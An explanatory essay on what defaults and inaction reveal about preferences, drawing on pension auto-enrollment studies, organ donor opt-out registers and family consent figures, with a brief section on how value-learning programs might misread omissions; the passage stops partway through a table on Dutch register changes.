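# Defaults and Inaction as Evidence of What People Prefer

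## What a record of inaction does and does not contain

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Some employers enroll new staff in a pension plan unless they object, others leave them out unless they apply, and several countries count adults as organ donors unless they refuse. Under any of these rules, some people get an outcome by omission, meaning that they could have acted and did not, whether or not they ever decided against acting. Economists use such data to work out what people want, as do researchers who build programs that learn from human behavior. How much they can learn from an omission depends on what was recorded about it, and most records contain very little.

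### Revealed preference

The usual way to infer what people want from what they do is revealed preference, the inference that a person prefers what they chose to what they could have chosen instead. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023), a paper on how people narrow down their options, gives a simple example. If a buyer chooses a red car over a gray one at the same price, the buyer must prefer red.

An observer can infer that the buyer of a red car preferred it to a gray one only if the observer knows which cars were for sale, the buyer was aware of them, and the buyer chose between them. If the dealer had sold the gray car that morning, or if it stood behind the building where the buyer never looked, the purchase is not evidence of whether the buyer prefers red or gray. An observer also can't infer a color preference from a driver whose employer gave them a red car.

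Being aware of an option includes understanding it. Someone who ticks a box marked "opt out" believing that it enrolls them has not revealed a dislike of the plan. Critics of revealed preference have raised this as an objection, since the method was supposed to rely on behavior alone. Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that the objection shows only that mental states are needed to describe the options, and that preference itself can still be interpreted in terms of behavior.

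*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feasible set, which is every option open to a person, from the choice set, which is the part of it the person chooses from. A person picks option *d* from choice set *C* when *U(d)* ≥ *U(c)* for every option *c* in *C*, where *U* is the value the person puts on each option. If *C* is the whole feasible set, the pick shows that the person values *d* at least as much as every other feasible option, but if *C* contains only *d*, the pick reveals nothing about what the person prefers.

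If a person considered at least *k* of *n* feasible options, their choice still places a bound on their preferences. They pick the best option they considered, and at most *n* − *k* options went unconsidered, so the pick must be among their *n* − *k* + 1 best. With five options and at least three considered, it is one of their top three. When there is a default and only one alternative, *n* = 2. If the person considered both, the default they kept is their favorite. If they may have considered only one, the default could be their first or second choice, so keeping it gives no information about which option they prefer. Researchers can recover some information if they can put an upper limit on the share of people who considered only one option, but this requires evidence about attention that the choices themselves do not provide.

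People often appear to consider only some of their options. When Barseghyan and colleagues applied their model to households choosing a car insurance deductible, they found that the choices of more than three in four households could be explained only if the household had considered just some of the deductibles. They also note that when electricity customers stay with their default supplier, a researcher cannot observe whether they ever considered the others.

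### One unreturned form

Suppose an employer leaves new staff out of the pension plan unless they return a form, and one employee never returns it. A year later, her file contains no form and no record of contributions. Quite different events could have led to the same file.

| What happened | What follows about her preference |
|---|---|
| She compared the two options and decided to stay out | She prefers to stay out |
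| She read the form and did not care either way | She is indifferent |
| She never read the form (inattention) | Nothing follows |
| She meant to return it and kept putting it off | She probably prefers to join |
| She wanted to join, but the paperwork was too much trouble (a high switching cost) | She prefers to join, by less than the trouble was worth to her |
| She took the default as her employer's advice | It depends on what she would want without the advice |

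A person who really wants to join a pension may still keep putting off the form. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) explain why in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, using an example that fits the form well. A person can make an investment that requires her to give up 4 units now and brings her 6 units one period later. She gives anything in the future half the weight of anything today. When she thinks about filling in the form on some later day, she counts both amounts at half, so the plan looks good: −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1. When that day comes, she counts the 4 units in full and the 6 still at half, so she waits: −4 + ½ × 6 = −1. The same calculation applies each day after that, so her file can stay blank all year even though she intends to join throughout.

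In a survey at one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. A survey answer doesn't commit anyone to saving more. The economists do not take such answers at face value, but they think it would be strange to ignore them.

Trust in whoever set the default is harder to interpret. *Nudging to donate organs*, a paper on donation policy, distinguishes two possibilities. People may have no settled preference between the options and adopt the policy-maker's, or they may have a real preference for whatever the policy-maker recommends. In the second case, our employee does reveal a preference by staying out, but it is more about following advice than about pensions, and her choice would reverse as soon as her employer changed the default.

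She may also have done nothing because she was unsure what she wanted and found it unpleasant to work out, a history that does not fit neatly into the table. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory experiment on generosity, treats avoiding effortful thinking as a rival explanation for passivity, which its design had to separate from the one under test. This avoidance is different from indifference, since she might care a great deal once she had thought about it.

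The explanation for her inaction could also change during the year. She could ignore the form in January, read it in March and put it off from then on.

### Event logs, panels and registers

These histories look the same in the file because most information systems exist to process actions. *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events* (Goedertier, Martens and colleagues, 2009) describes how to reconstruct the way an organization operates from its event logs, the running lists of what happened in its computer systems. Each event in the paper's format has an identifier, the case it belongs to, an activity type, an event type and a time. Someone applying for a driver's license leaves one entry for applying, another for attending classes and another for taking the theory exam. If the applicant could have taken the exam in a given week but didn't, the log normally has no entry for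 that.

These computer scientists do add "negative events" to their logs, but these mark activities presumed impossible at a given step, not omissions. Their algorithm goes through each sequence and checks, at each step, whether some other activity ever took place at that point in a similar sequence. It inserts a negative event only if the activity never did. It would therefore add nothing to the record of the employee who didn't return the pension form, because colleagues in the same position returned theirs, which shows that returning it was possible.

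An omission can be identified only with an opportunity record, which is data showing that the person could have acted at a given moment. Here that would be a dated entry showing that the employer sent the form and that she was eligible to join. A note of whether she opened the message would also help in judging whether she was inattentive. Even then, the data would not show whether she decided against joining, because the payroll system doesn't need to act on that decision and so has no field for it.

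A blank in a record may not mean "no". *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring on Positive and Unlabelled Event Logs* describes positive and unlabelled data sets, in which some cases carry a positive label and the rest carry none, though some of the rest may also be positive. For example, a company that hears only from customers who complain cannot assume that everyone else is satisfied.

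A panel records inaction better than an event log because it follows the same people at regular intervals. A monthly payroll panel has a row for every employee every month, including the months in which nothing happened. An analyst can compute what share of eligible staff joined in each month and see whether that share changed after a reminder. But twelve monthly rows showing that an employee has not joined might reflect one decision in January or no decision at all, so an analyst who treats them as twelve choices will badly overstate the evidence.

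Another arrangement is a register with a code for "no answer", such as the Dutch organ donor register. According to CBS's *Donor Act*, an explainer from the national statistics office, the register has included every adult since a change in the law took effect on 1 July 2020, and those who state no preference are entered as "no objection". The Donor Register's *What happens if you do not record a choice?* explains that people enter "yes" themselves, while the government enters "no objection" if someone records no choice after two letters. Both entries count as permission, but "no objection" also shows that the government asked and the person did not answer, which an event log would omit. ZorgKrant.nl's *Steeds meer mensen hebben ‘geen bezwaar tegen orgaandonatie’* (2026) reports that 3.4 million adults, a quarter of the total, had this entry on 1 January 2026.

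The separate code matters a good deal in some places. According to the 2025 figures in CBS's *8.1 million adults are registered for organ donation*, 47 percent of adults in the town of Urk counted as donors, but only 15 percent had said yes and the other 32 percent had said nothing. A register that merged the two entries would have made the town look about three times as willing to donate as its explicit answers show.

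The code does not record why people failed to register, and the statistics office did not investigate the reasons, as DutchNews.nl (2025) pointed out. CBS reports that 15,000 people moved from "no objection" to refusal in 2024, and 11,000 moved from it to consent or to letting someone else decide. Unless they changed their minds in the meantime, some of these people had objected all along without registering it. But these 26,000 people are under 1 percent of everyone with the code, and people who change their entry are probably not typical of those who leave it alone. Silence is also much more common among adults under 25 (41 percent) than among those aged 75 and over (14 percent), which fits inattention and delay but fits equally well with young people not having made up their minds.

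### What people choose and what serves them

Even if the record included every opportunity and every moment of attention, there would still be a gap between what people pick and what is good for them. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two are the same, and sometimes this is harmless. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, for example, has shown a taste worth respecting. But when a worker puts all of her retirement savings into her employer's stock, her choice may reflect a mistake about risk as much as a taste for it, because workers in surveys rate that investment, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund.

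Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that the two kinds of preference may differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. They do not explain the order, but there is a fair case for putting passive choice first, because the person may not have made a choice at all, while the other four can distort choices that people do make. They grant that accepting a default could in theory be a conscious and meaningful decision, but they offer evidence that it often is not. At four firms, automatic enrollment raised pension participation by 50 to 67 percentage points. The interests of a firm's staff can hardly have changed that much just because the default did.

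The signs also tend to occur together. Complexity raises the share of people who accept a default, and workers saving for retirement get little feedback on whether they have saved the right amount until they have little time left to adjust.

None of this shows that people who stay with a default secretly want to leave it. Beshears and colleagues use behavior as evidence alongside other evidence, such as what people choose when they must decide without a default, what experienced people do, and what people report about themselves. Even if preferences are simply patterns of choice, with no true preference behind them, a blank form doesn't show which option a person prefers if the pattern reverses whenever the default does. Such a pattern gives no single ranking of the two options.

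### Programs that learn from behavior

The same difficulty arises for a value learner, a program that infers what people want from their behavior or other evidence. One family of methods for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, and the program learns behavior that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and searches for a reward function that would make that behavior sensible.

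This is close to revealed preference in computational form, and it likewise requires a model of what else the person could have done and of how people turn wants into actions. How far an omission should shift the program's estimate depends on how much more likely someone who wants the default is to make it than someone who does not. A designer who does not consider this comparison still builds in an answer through the program's data and assumptions. If the program receives only an event log, the employee with the unreturned form does not appear in its data. If it receives the monthly panel and is built to assume that people reconsider their options each month and choose the best one, it will count her as having turned down the pension twelve times.

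## Pension enrollment before and after a change of default

Until April 1, 1998, new employees at a large American health care and insurance company had to sign up for its 401(k), the usual workplace pension in the United States, into which employees pay part of their salary. From that date, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3 percent of their salary into a money market fund, a very cautious investment, unless they chose otherwise. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared people who joined the company in the year before the change with those who joined in the year after. By the middle of 1999, 49 percent of the earlier group and 86 percent of the later group were in the plan, although the earlier group had had longer to sign up.

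People are unlikely to have timed their job applications around a pension form, so the two groups should have had similar preferences on average. The default effect is therefore about 37 percentage points. An analyst who treated enrollment as a preference would conclude from the later group's records alone that six in seven new employees wanted the pension, and from the earlier group's alone that half did not. These conclusions cannot both be right about such similar people. The analyst could not tell from either set of records which was right because, unlike new staff at some other firms, neither group had to make a decision.

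The default also affected how much people saved. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research and reports that 65 percent of the later group contributed exactly 3 percent. Few of the people who joined before the switch had chosen both 3 percent and the money market fund, but most of the later group kept the rate and fund the company had set. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. If automatic enrollment had only spared people the paperwork for a pension they already had in mind, they should have spread out over different rates and funds once they were in, much as earlier members had.

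### A default that suited almost nobody

Three percent of salary is modest, and some people may have stayed because it was close enough to what they wanted. That explanation is much harder to apply to the British company that is the main subject of Beshears, Guo and colleagues' paper, where new staff were enrolled at 12 percent of salary. The company added nothing to the first 12 percent an employee paid in but matched the next 6 percent pound for pound, so employees who stayed at the default missed an employer contribution of up to 6 percent of salary.

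Even an employee who wanted to save an average of 12 percent a year could usually do better by contributing 6 percent one year and 18 percent the next. She would put aside the same amount of her own money and collect the match once. Anyone who wanted the match had to keep up the higher rate until the next annual enrollment period, so a few people may still have had a reason to contribute exactly 12 percent, but it is hard to believe that many did.

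The economists followed 671 employees through their first year. After three months, 35 percent had never moved from the default, and after twelve months 25 percent had not. In plans with lower defaults, about half of employees typically remain at the default after twelve months, though the figure ranged from 33 to 71 percent in comparable studies of 3 percent defaults. People seem to leave a default faster when it suits them badly. If so, staying is at least weak evidence that the default is not too far from what a person wants. The evidence is limited because the economists had no data on employees of the same company who joined under a different default, and its staff may have differed from those in the other studies.

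Most people who left the 12 percent rate chose one far from it. By the end of the year, 31 percent of the sample were contributing 4 percent, the lowest rate the plan ordinarily allowed, and 10 percent were contributing 18 percent, the rate that earned the full match. Very few were contributing just above or just below 12 percent. This makes it unlikely that the quarter who stayed at 12 percent did so because it was a popular rate.

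The employees who stayed also earned, on average, about a third less than the economists would have predicted from everyone else's salaries and contribution rates. Lower-paid staff may have stayed because 12 percent suited them, or because they found it harder to leave, for example because they put off financial decisions or did not feel able to make them.

Beshears, Guo and colleagues tested whether the 12 percent default suited the lower-paid staff who stayed at it by looking at employees who left it. Lower-paid staff who left moved further from 12 percent on average than higher-paid staff who left. If the lower-paid staff who stayed had similar wishes, the default suited them less well than it suited their better-paid colleagues, and they should have left sooner. The economists also show that contribution rates in the two income groups do not fit a model in which the chance of leaving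 rises with the distance between the default and a person's ideal rate in the same way for everyone. They conclude that higher barriers to making a decision explain at least part of the difference between the groups, but they could not identify those barriers.

A program that counted every stay at 12 percent as equally good evidence of a preference would therefore make larger errors about poorer employees.

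The same employees were more passive about their investments than about their contribution rate, which suggests that passivity depends on the decision as well as the person. Sixty-six percent kept the default mix of bonds and shares all year, and 73 percent of these had changed their contribution rate. Employees who changed their rate had dealt with their pension at least once, so never having looked at the plan can't explain why they kept the default mix. They may have thought the mix was fine, taken it as the company's recommendation, or found it too difficult to choose among eleven funds.

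### Active and passive savers in Denmark

Even so, some people seem to be more passive than others across several decisions. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2014) used tax records covering the whole population of Denmark from 1995 to 2009 and estimated that about 15 percent of people are active savers and 85 percent are passive. In their model, an active saver chooses how much to save after taking account of tax subsidies and of anything the employer or government pays in automatically, while a passive saver pays a fixed amount into a pension regardless of either.

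One of their tests used workers who changed jobs. Danish employers contribute different amounts to their employees' pensions, and workers often contribute too. A worker who moves to an employer that contributes more can offset the increase by contributing less herself. The omission here is failing to reduce her own contribution, which differs slightly from failing to opt out because she could not refuse the employer's contribution.

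Chetty and colleagues studied workers whose new employer contributed at least 3 percent of salary more to their pensions than the old one had. Among those who had been making their own contributions, employer payments rose by an average of 5.64 percent of salary, and workers reduced their own by only 0.56 percent, so about nine-tenths of the increase stayed in their pensions. More than 40 percent of these workers left their own payments unchanged. Total saving, including ordinary accounts, rose by about 80 percent of the increase in employer payments, so workers offset little of the increase by saving less elsewhere.

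The results were just as large for workers who had moved because their old employer laid off many staff at once. This is evidence against the possibility that the apparent passivity was really a choice, made by people who wanted to save more and looked for employers with better pensions. It is also hard to see why anyone would change jobs to save more when they could raise their own contribution to the same kind of account.

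Denmark provided another test between 1998 and 2003, when it made everyone pay 1 percent of earnings into a retirement account. Many people were already saving more than that voluntarily and could have cut back by the same amount, but their total saving still rose by nearly 1 percent of earnings.

The third test involved a change in incentives. In 1999 the government cut the tax subsidy for one type of pension account, but only for people in the top tax bracket. Contributions in that bracket fell sharply, and 19 percent of previous contributors accounted for the whole fall, mostly by stopping altogether. The other 81 percent changed nothing, which is close to the 85 percent in the other tests, although the kind of decision was quite different.

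People who often changed their pension contributions in other years responded more to the subsidy cut and were more likely to offset what a new employer paid in, which also supports the split between active and passive savers. Active savers tended to be wealthier and older, and more of them had studied economics. A person's past changes may therefore help us interpret later inaction. If someone usually adjusts her pension every year but leaves it alone this year, her inaction is better evidence that she is content than the inaction of someone who has never adjusted it.

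In this study, "passive" describes how people responded, and Chetty and colleagues deliberately leave the reason open in their model. They mention fixed costs of making a change, procrastination and lack of information, but their results do not depend on which of these applies. A saver who read about the subsidy cut, worked out that adjusting would gain her very little and decided not to bother would also count as passive. The 85 percent is therefore an estimate of the share of people who did not adjust when the incentives changed, and cannot be used as an estimate of the share who had no view about their savings.

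### What employees did after the first year

If people often stay in a pension they did not choose, what they do later might show what they wanted. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed employees at nine American firms that changed their defaults between 2005 and 2011, comparing 62,430 who joined in the year after a change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

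They wanted to know how much the default added to retirement savings in the long run, including when people change jobs. For each employee, they calculated the constant share of salary that, with a 5 percent annual return, would have produced the person's actual savings, after withdrawals, by the time they left the firm. They then assumed that people would behave the same way in every later job and that those employers would have the same rules. By this measure, automatic enrollment raised saving by 0.6 percent of income.

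PLANSPONSOR's *Are Auto Features Falling Short of Expectations?* covers a talk in New York in which Laibson explained how the estimate gets so small after starting more than three times as large.

| What the estimate takes into account | Extra saving from automatic enrollment (percent of income) |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, projected forward | 2.2 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.84 |
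| Employer contributions that people lose by leaving early | 1.48 |
| Cash that people withdraw when they leave | 0.63 |

The change between one year and five is the most useful for judging what a failure to enroll shows. At two of the firms that introduced automatic enrollment alone, the gap narrowed because employees who had to sign up raised their contributions faster than those the firm had enrolled. The economist Taha Choukhmane found the same pattern in other plans. Many people who had not joined after a few months were evidently not refusing a pension for good. This doesn't prove that they wanted one from the start, since they may later have had more money to spare or more reason to stay with the firm.

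At another firm, where the default contribution rate was 5 percent, contributions under automatic enrollment were initially higher by 2.3 percent of income, but the difference fell to 0.6 percent by the end of the first year. Participation remained well above its old level, so Choi and colleagues infer that some employees would have saved more without the default. The people saving 5 percent therefore probably included some who would otherwise have saved nothing and some who would have saved more, so it would be wrong to conclude that they all preferred to save 5 percent.

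Several firms also introduced automatic escalation, under which an employee's contribution rises by 1 percent of salary each year unless she opts out. An earlier study by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler had found that about 85 percent of people accepted this when it was the default. However, for all but one of the plans, their data ended before the first increase was due, so they could count only people who opted out in advance. Choi and colleagues counted actual increases. At five firms, only 40 percent of employees still working there on the first escalation date had their contributions go up. In a larger group of 21 plans, the figure was 43 percent on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third.

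An employee's failure to object to next year's increase was therefore poor evidence that she would accept it when it came. But not everyone whose contribution rate stayed the same had refused an increase. At one firm, only 17 percent of employees had their rate raised, partly because many others had already chosen to contribute at or above the 6 percent maximum for automatic increases. Among those below the maximum, 43 percent had their rate raised. Acceptance also varies between plans. At plans run by the investment company Vanguard, it was about 60 percent on each of the first three increase dates. Choi and colleagues suggest that the employees they studied may have been more aware of each date.

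Even employees who accepted an increase usually saved no more than they would have otherwise. Employees without automatic escalation raised their contributions at a similar pace, so the policy increased long-run saving by only 0.2 percent of income according to the December 2024 text, or 0.3 percent according to the abstract on the NBER's website.

Withdrawals are the largest step in the table. On average, employees cashed out 42 percent of their balances when they left, and those who had joined under the new defaults cashed out about 9 percentage points more than those who had joined earlier. Some of them may never have wanted a pension and may have taken their money back at the first opportunity, but automatic enrollment also created many small accounts. An employer could close an account with less than $1,000 in it and send the former employee a check without asking, and nearly all the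 money in such accounts came out as cash. When Choi and colleagues compared people with similar balances, those who had joined under the old and new defaults withdrew at similar rates. Many of the withdrawals from small accounts were probably omissions too, since the former employee got the check by not arranging anything else.

This may partly explain why automatic contributions had such lasting effects in Denmark, where savers faced penalties for early withdrawal and the increase in saving after a job change persisted for at least ten years. The American results also suggest that people are less passive over several years than they first appear. At the firms with automatic enrollment alone, about half of the employees who were still there after five years had changed their contribution at least twice since their fourth month. Records that cover only the first few months don't include these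 changes.

### The same workers under both defaults

The American comparisons are all between different people, so they cannot identify which individuals followed the default. A reform in Germany made it possible to identify such individuals among some workers. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, studied people in "mini-jobs", which at the time paid up to about €450 a month. These workers can choose whether to contribute to the public pension. Those who started a mini-job before 2013 contributed only if they opted in, while those who started later contributed unless they opted out.

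The choice is much simpler than in a 401(k). The contribution rate is fixed by law, the employer pays the same either way, there are no funds to pick, and leaving takes a one-page form. Joining is also not a particularly good deal for most of these workers. In 2013, someone earning €450 a month paid €17.50 a month to be enrolled, and a full year of payments added about €0.93 to her monthly pension. She would need to draw the pension for almost 19 years to get her money back, even ignoring the long wait before it starts.

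About 6 percent of new mini-job workers enrolled before the reform made enrollment the default, and 29 percent did afterward. The estimated effect of the default was 23 percentage points. About 70 percent of workers opted out immediately, far more than in a typical American plan. Among those still in the job after a year, the effect was about 16 percentage points. The economists attributed most of this drop to who remained, because people who keep a mini-job longer were already more likely to enroll under the old rule. They found little sign of workers opting out late.

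Some workers started mini-jobs both before and after the reform, so Bucher-Koenen and colleagues could see what the same person did under each default. Of these workers, 63 percent never enrolled, and 17 percent always followed the default. The remaining fifth must have enrolled under both defaults or changed their behavior in some other way.

Under the old rule, the 63 percent and the 17 percent all did nothing and stayed out, so an analyst looking at records from 2012 could not have told them apart. After the reform, the 63 percent filled in the form to leave and the 17 percent didn't. The change in the default suggests that the workers who never enrolled are consistent choosers, people who would pick the same option whichever was the default. This assumes that they wanted the same thing at both times, which is plausible for jobs a year or two apart but less so for longer gaps. People who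 start several mini-jobs may also know the rules better than most, and the default effect was indeed smaller among workers with more mini-job experience.

The economists also linked pension records to a household survey that asked workers whether they were enrolled. About a quarter answered incorrectly, and the default effect was almost twice as large for them as for workers who knew their status. A worker who is enrolled but believes she is not can hardly be said to have chosen the pension, so these workers' enrollment records are very poor evidence of what they prefer.

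Still, the workers who stayed enrolled were not a random selection. The default effect was larger among people close to the minimum years of contributions that public pensions require. A worker one month short of the five years needed for any pension, for example, can gain a great deal by enrolling. The effect was smaller among people with very low earnings, who had to pay extra to enroll and got nothing more for it. People seem to have been more willing to leave when the default was bad for them, as they were at the British company with the 12 percent default. Inaction can therefore carry some information about what a person stands to gain, even if it is a poor guide to any one person's wishes.

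Enrollment was a particularly poor guide to the preferences of workers who were short of money. About half of those surveyed could not easily spare or borrow money, and the economists argue that many of them would be better off keeping the €17.50. Yet they were not significantly more likely to opt out than other workers, and they made up 49 percent of those enrolled after the reform. Some may have wanted a pension despite the cost, and others may not have known that they were paying for one. A worker who went along with both defaults appears in the pension records as unenrolled in one job and enrolled in another, although she never filled in a form.

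## Organ donor registers and what families do with them

Default effects in organ donation look even larger than those in pensions. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compared eleven European countries by "effective consent", the share of people who count as having agreed to donate their organs after death. This share averaged about 15 percent in the four opt-in countries, where people become donors only by registering, and 98 percent in the seven opt-out countries, where everyone is a donor unless they object. Even the highest opt-in figure, 27.5 percent in the Netherlands, was far below the lowest opt-out figure, 85.9 percent.

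In an opt-in country, effective consent is the share of people who said yes, while in an opt-out country it is the share who did not say no, including everyone who never responded. The highest figure in the comparison, 99.98 percent, therefore means only that about 2 people in 10,000 had registered an objection.

The definition alone can produce a very large gap, as the British register illustrates. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025), 41.6 percent of the UK population had registered as donors by the end of March 2025 and 3.9 percent had registered a refusal. The other 54.5 percent had registered nothing. Effective consent in the UK is therefore about 42 percent if silence counts as no and about 96 percent if it counts as yes, for the same people on the same day. (The second figure is a little too high, because the law does not presume consent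 from children and a few other groups.)

Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment, according to *In the Literature* (2005), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal. Some participants imagined that they had just moved to a state where people are not donors by default (opt-in), and others imagined a state where people are donors by default (opt-out). Both groups could confirm or change that status. A third group had to choose without a default. The share agreeing to donate was 42 percent under opt-in, 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent with no default.

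In this sample, the opt-out default came much closer than the opt-in default to what people chose when they had to choose. Everyone saw the question, so the 40-point default effect can't be due to people who never saw the form. But the sample was small and nobody's answer made them a donor, so it would be unwise to treat 79 percent as the real level of willingness. Of the 10.6 million Dutch adults who had recorded an actual choice by 2025, only 45 percent had said yes, although they could also leave the decision to someone else, an option the experiment did not offer.

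### Whether more people become donors

If silent people are willing donors, a country that starts to count their silence as consent should get more donations. Comparisons between countries mostly fit this. In a follow-up paper, *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), Johnson and Goldstein found that opt-out countries had significantly higher rates of actual donation as well as agreement. In *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (2025), Felder and Abbasi compared 26 countries between 2002 and 2022 and found 56 transplants from deceased donors per million people in opt-out countries, against 49 in opt-in countries. After they adjusted for health spending and religion, the difference was 9 to 10 per million.

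Opt-out countries differ from opt-in countries in many ways besides their consent rules. In Felder and Abbasi's data, 10 of the 16 opt-out countries had a Catholic majority, compared with 2 of the 10 opt-in countries, and only the Netherlands changed its rule during the period studied. Hospitals also matter a great deal. Spain, which has the highest donation rate in the world, adopted an opt-out law in 1979, but its donation rate did not start to rise until ten years later, after it had begun to build a network of transplant coordinators. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of earlier research, treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

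Countries that switched to opt-out provide a better test, but few have usable data. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, identified 39 opt-out countries but could use only five: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Most of the others had switched before reliable records began. Across the five, the odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year both before and after the change. The switch itself was associated with a fall of 1.7 percent in the odds, with a plausible range from a fall of 6.6 percent to a rise of 3.5 percent. By their calculation, the data were about 160 times more probable if the switch had no effect than if it had one.

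That result is an average over five countries, so donation rates may still have risen in some of them. For each country that switched, Schulze Spuentrup (2023) constructed a "synthetic" counterpart, a weighted mix of countries that had kept their law. The study found that donation rates in Argentina and Wales were substantially higher than they would have been without the change.

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, came to similar conclusions about those two countries. They followed 24 countries from 2000 to 2023, six of which switched from opt-in to opt-out, and compared the change in each of those six with the change in countries that kept opt-in. Their estimates are in donors per million people per year.

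| Country and year of the switch | Change in deceased donors | Change in living donors |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina, 2005 | +5.22 | −4.90 |
| Wales, 2015 | +4.92 | −3.64 |
| England, 2020 | −3.25 | −7.41 |
| Netherlands, 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20 |
| Scotland, 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55 |
| Average | +1.21 | −4.59 |

The average rise in deceased donors is 7 percent, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a small fall or a rise of around 18 percent. The fall in living donors, most of whom give a kidney, is 29 percent and statistically significant. Güntürkün and colleagues think people become less willing to give a kidney while alive because they believe the opt-out law has solved the shortage.

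They tested this with a survey in Germany, which has an opt-in rule, and Austria, which has an opt-out rule. Austrians were less willing than Germans to donate to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but equally willing to donate to close family. Before answering, the Austrians had read that 99.5 percent of people in their country were registered donors, while the Germans had read 36 percent. The Austrian number is an effective consent figure, which counts silence as agreement, so anyone who took it at face value could easily think there were plenty of donors.

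The economist Stefan Felder disputes the fall in living donors, and the University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?* summarizes the objections. The result depends heavily on including Turkey and Cyprus, where living donation is very volatile, and on the assumption that people respond before the law takes effect. For the three countries that switched in 2020 and 2021, that assumption moves pandemic years into the period after the change. When Felder drops the assumption, the fall in living donors disappears and the rise in deceased donors becomes significant. Dallacker and colleagues found that the pandemic reduced the odds of donation by about a fifth, which is a serious problem for any study of these three countries.

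The size of the effect on deceased donors is therefore still open, and it may well be positive. But on any of these estimates, it is much smaller than the jump in effective consent. Dallacker and colleagues point out that when doctors respect relatives' wishes, the default matters only if neither the dead person nor the relatives expressed a preference. They cite an earlier analysis in which switching to opt-out under this practice raises the number of donors by 0 to 5 percent. For most people who recorded no choice and are reclassified by an opt-out law, relatives would have decided under the old law and still decide under the new one.

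### Families and deemed consent

The UK has the most useful figures on what relatives decide. All four UK nations now have deemed consent, which means the law presumes consent if a person recorded no decision, but donation still goes ahead only if the family supports it. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which runs organ donation in the UK, reports that deemed consent applied in 1,092 cases in the year to March 2026 and that families refused in 602 of them (55 percent). When families knew their relative had decided to donate, almost 90 percent supported it.

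Figures for the previous year show more of the detail.

| What the patient had decided | Families asked | Families who supported donation |
|---|---|---|
| To donate | 1,292 | 86.5% |
| No known decision, deemed consent applied | 1,003 | 48.2% |
| No known decision, deemed consent did not apply | 300 | 37.7% |
| Not to donate | 316 | 0% |

Families do not treat silence as a yes, even when the law presumes consent. Their rate of support for donation was about 10 points higher when deemed consent applied than when it did not, but the cases where it did not apply include children, so the difference may have little to do with the law.

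Families seem to follow a spoken decision nearly as often as a written one. The deemed group in Scotland's statistics includes people who had only told someone that they wanted to donate. There were 13 such people that year, and the published rates with and without them imply that 12 of the 13 families agreed. The number is tiny, but these cases show that a person with nothing on the register may have made a decision and told their family.

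Dallacker and colleagues explain the difference between silence and a stated decision with experimental evidence that people see a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. Relatives who are unsure are more likely to refuse. Much like an analyst with a register, they have to work out what someone wanted from that person's inaction, but they may also remember a conversation, or know about the person's religion or fear of hospitals.

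Using the families' answers to estimate how many silent people had wanted to donate depends on assumptions about the families. Suppose every family knew its relative's unregistered wish and acted on it as families did on known wishes, supporting donation for 86.5 percent of those who wanted to donate and none of those who did not. If *w* is the share of silent people who wanted to donate, then 0.865 × *w* = 0.482, so *w* is about 56 percent.

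Many families did not know what their relative wanted. Some probably refused because they were unsure, although their relative would have been happy to donate, which would make the true share higher than 56 percent. Others may have agreed because they liked the idea themselves, although their relative had never considered it or would have hated it, which would make the true share lower. The figures do not show which mistake is more common.

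A family's refusal is therefore not the dead person's preference. Families sometimes refuse even when they know that their relative wanted to donate. In the year to March 2026, 167 families overruled a relative who had registered a decision to donate or told them of one. Relatives and doctors interviewed for the *Evaluatie van de gewijzigde Wet op orgaandonatie* (2024), the official evaluation of the Dutch donor law, said that arranging a donation can delay the end of treatment by twenty to forty hours, which often puts families off. Doctors also said that they almost never go ahead when relatives disagree with each other, whatever the patient had registered.

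A program given only the final outcome might infer from the lack of a donation that the patient had objected. It could not distinguish the 167 people who had said yes from people who had registered a refusal. When someone else makes the decision, the outcome should count first as evidence about the decision-maker, and as evidence about the patient only to the extent that the decision-maker knew and followed the patient's wishes.

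### What happened when Dutch silence began to count as consent

The Dutch "no objection" code legally gives the same permission as a yes, so doctors don't need the relatives' permission. But doctors told the evaluators that they almost always follow the relatives' wishes when the entry is "no objection", and that most relatives take the code to mean that the family may or must decide. This evidence comes from interviews, so it doesn't provide a Dutch refusal rate to compare with the British 55 percent.

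The register is more informative about how people responded to the change in the law. Before July 2020, people who recorded nothing were not on the register, and their relatives decided about donation. The government then wrote to everyone who had not registered and warned them that further silence would count as permission. The evaluation gives the number of people with each type of entry before and after the change.

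| Recorded choice | In 2020, before the change | Net increase by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 3.82 million (55%) | 0.99 million (27%) |
| No consent | 2.32 million (33%) | 2.01 million (55%) |
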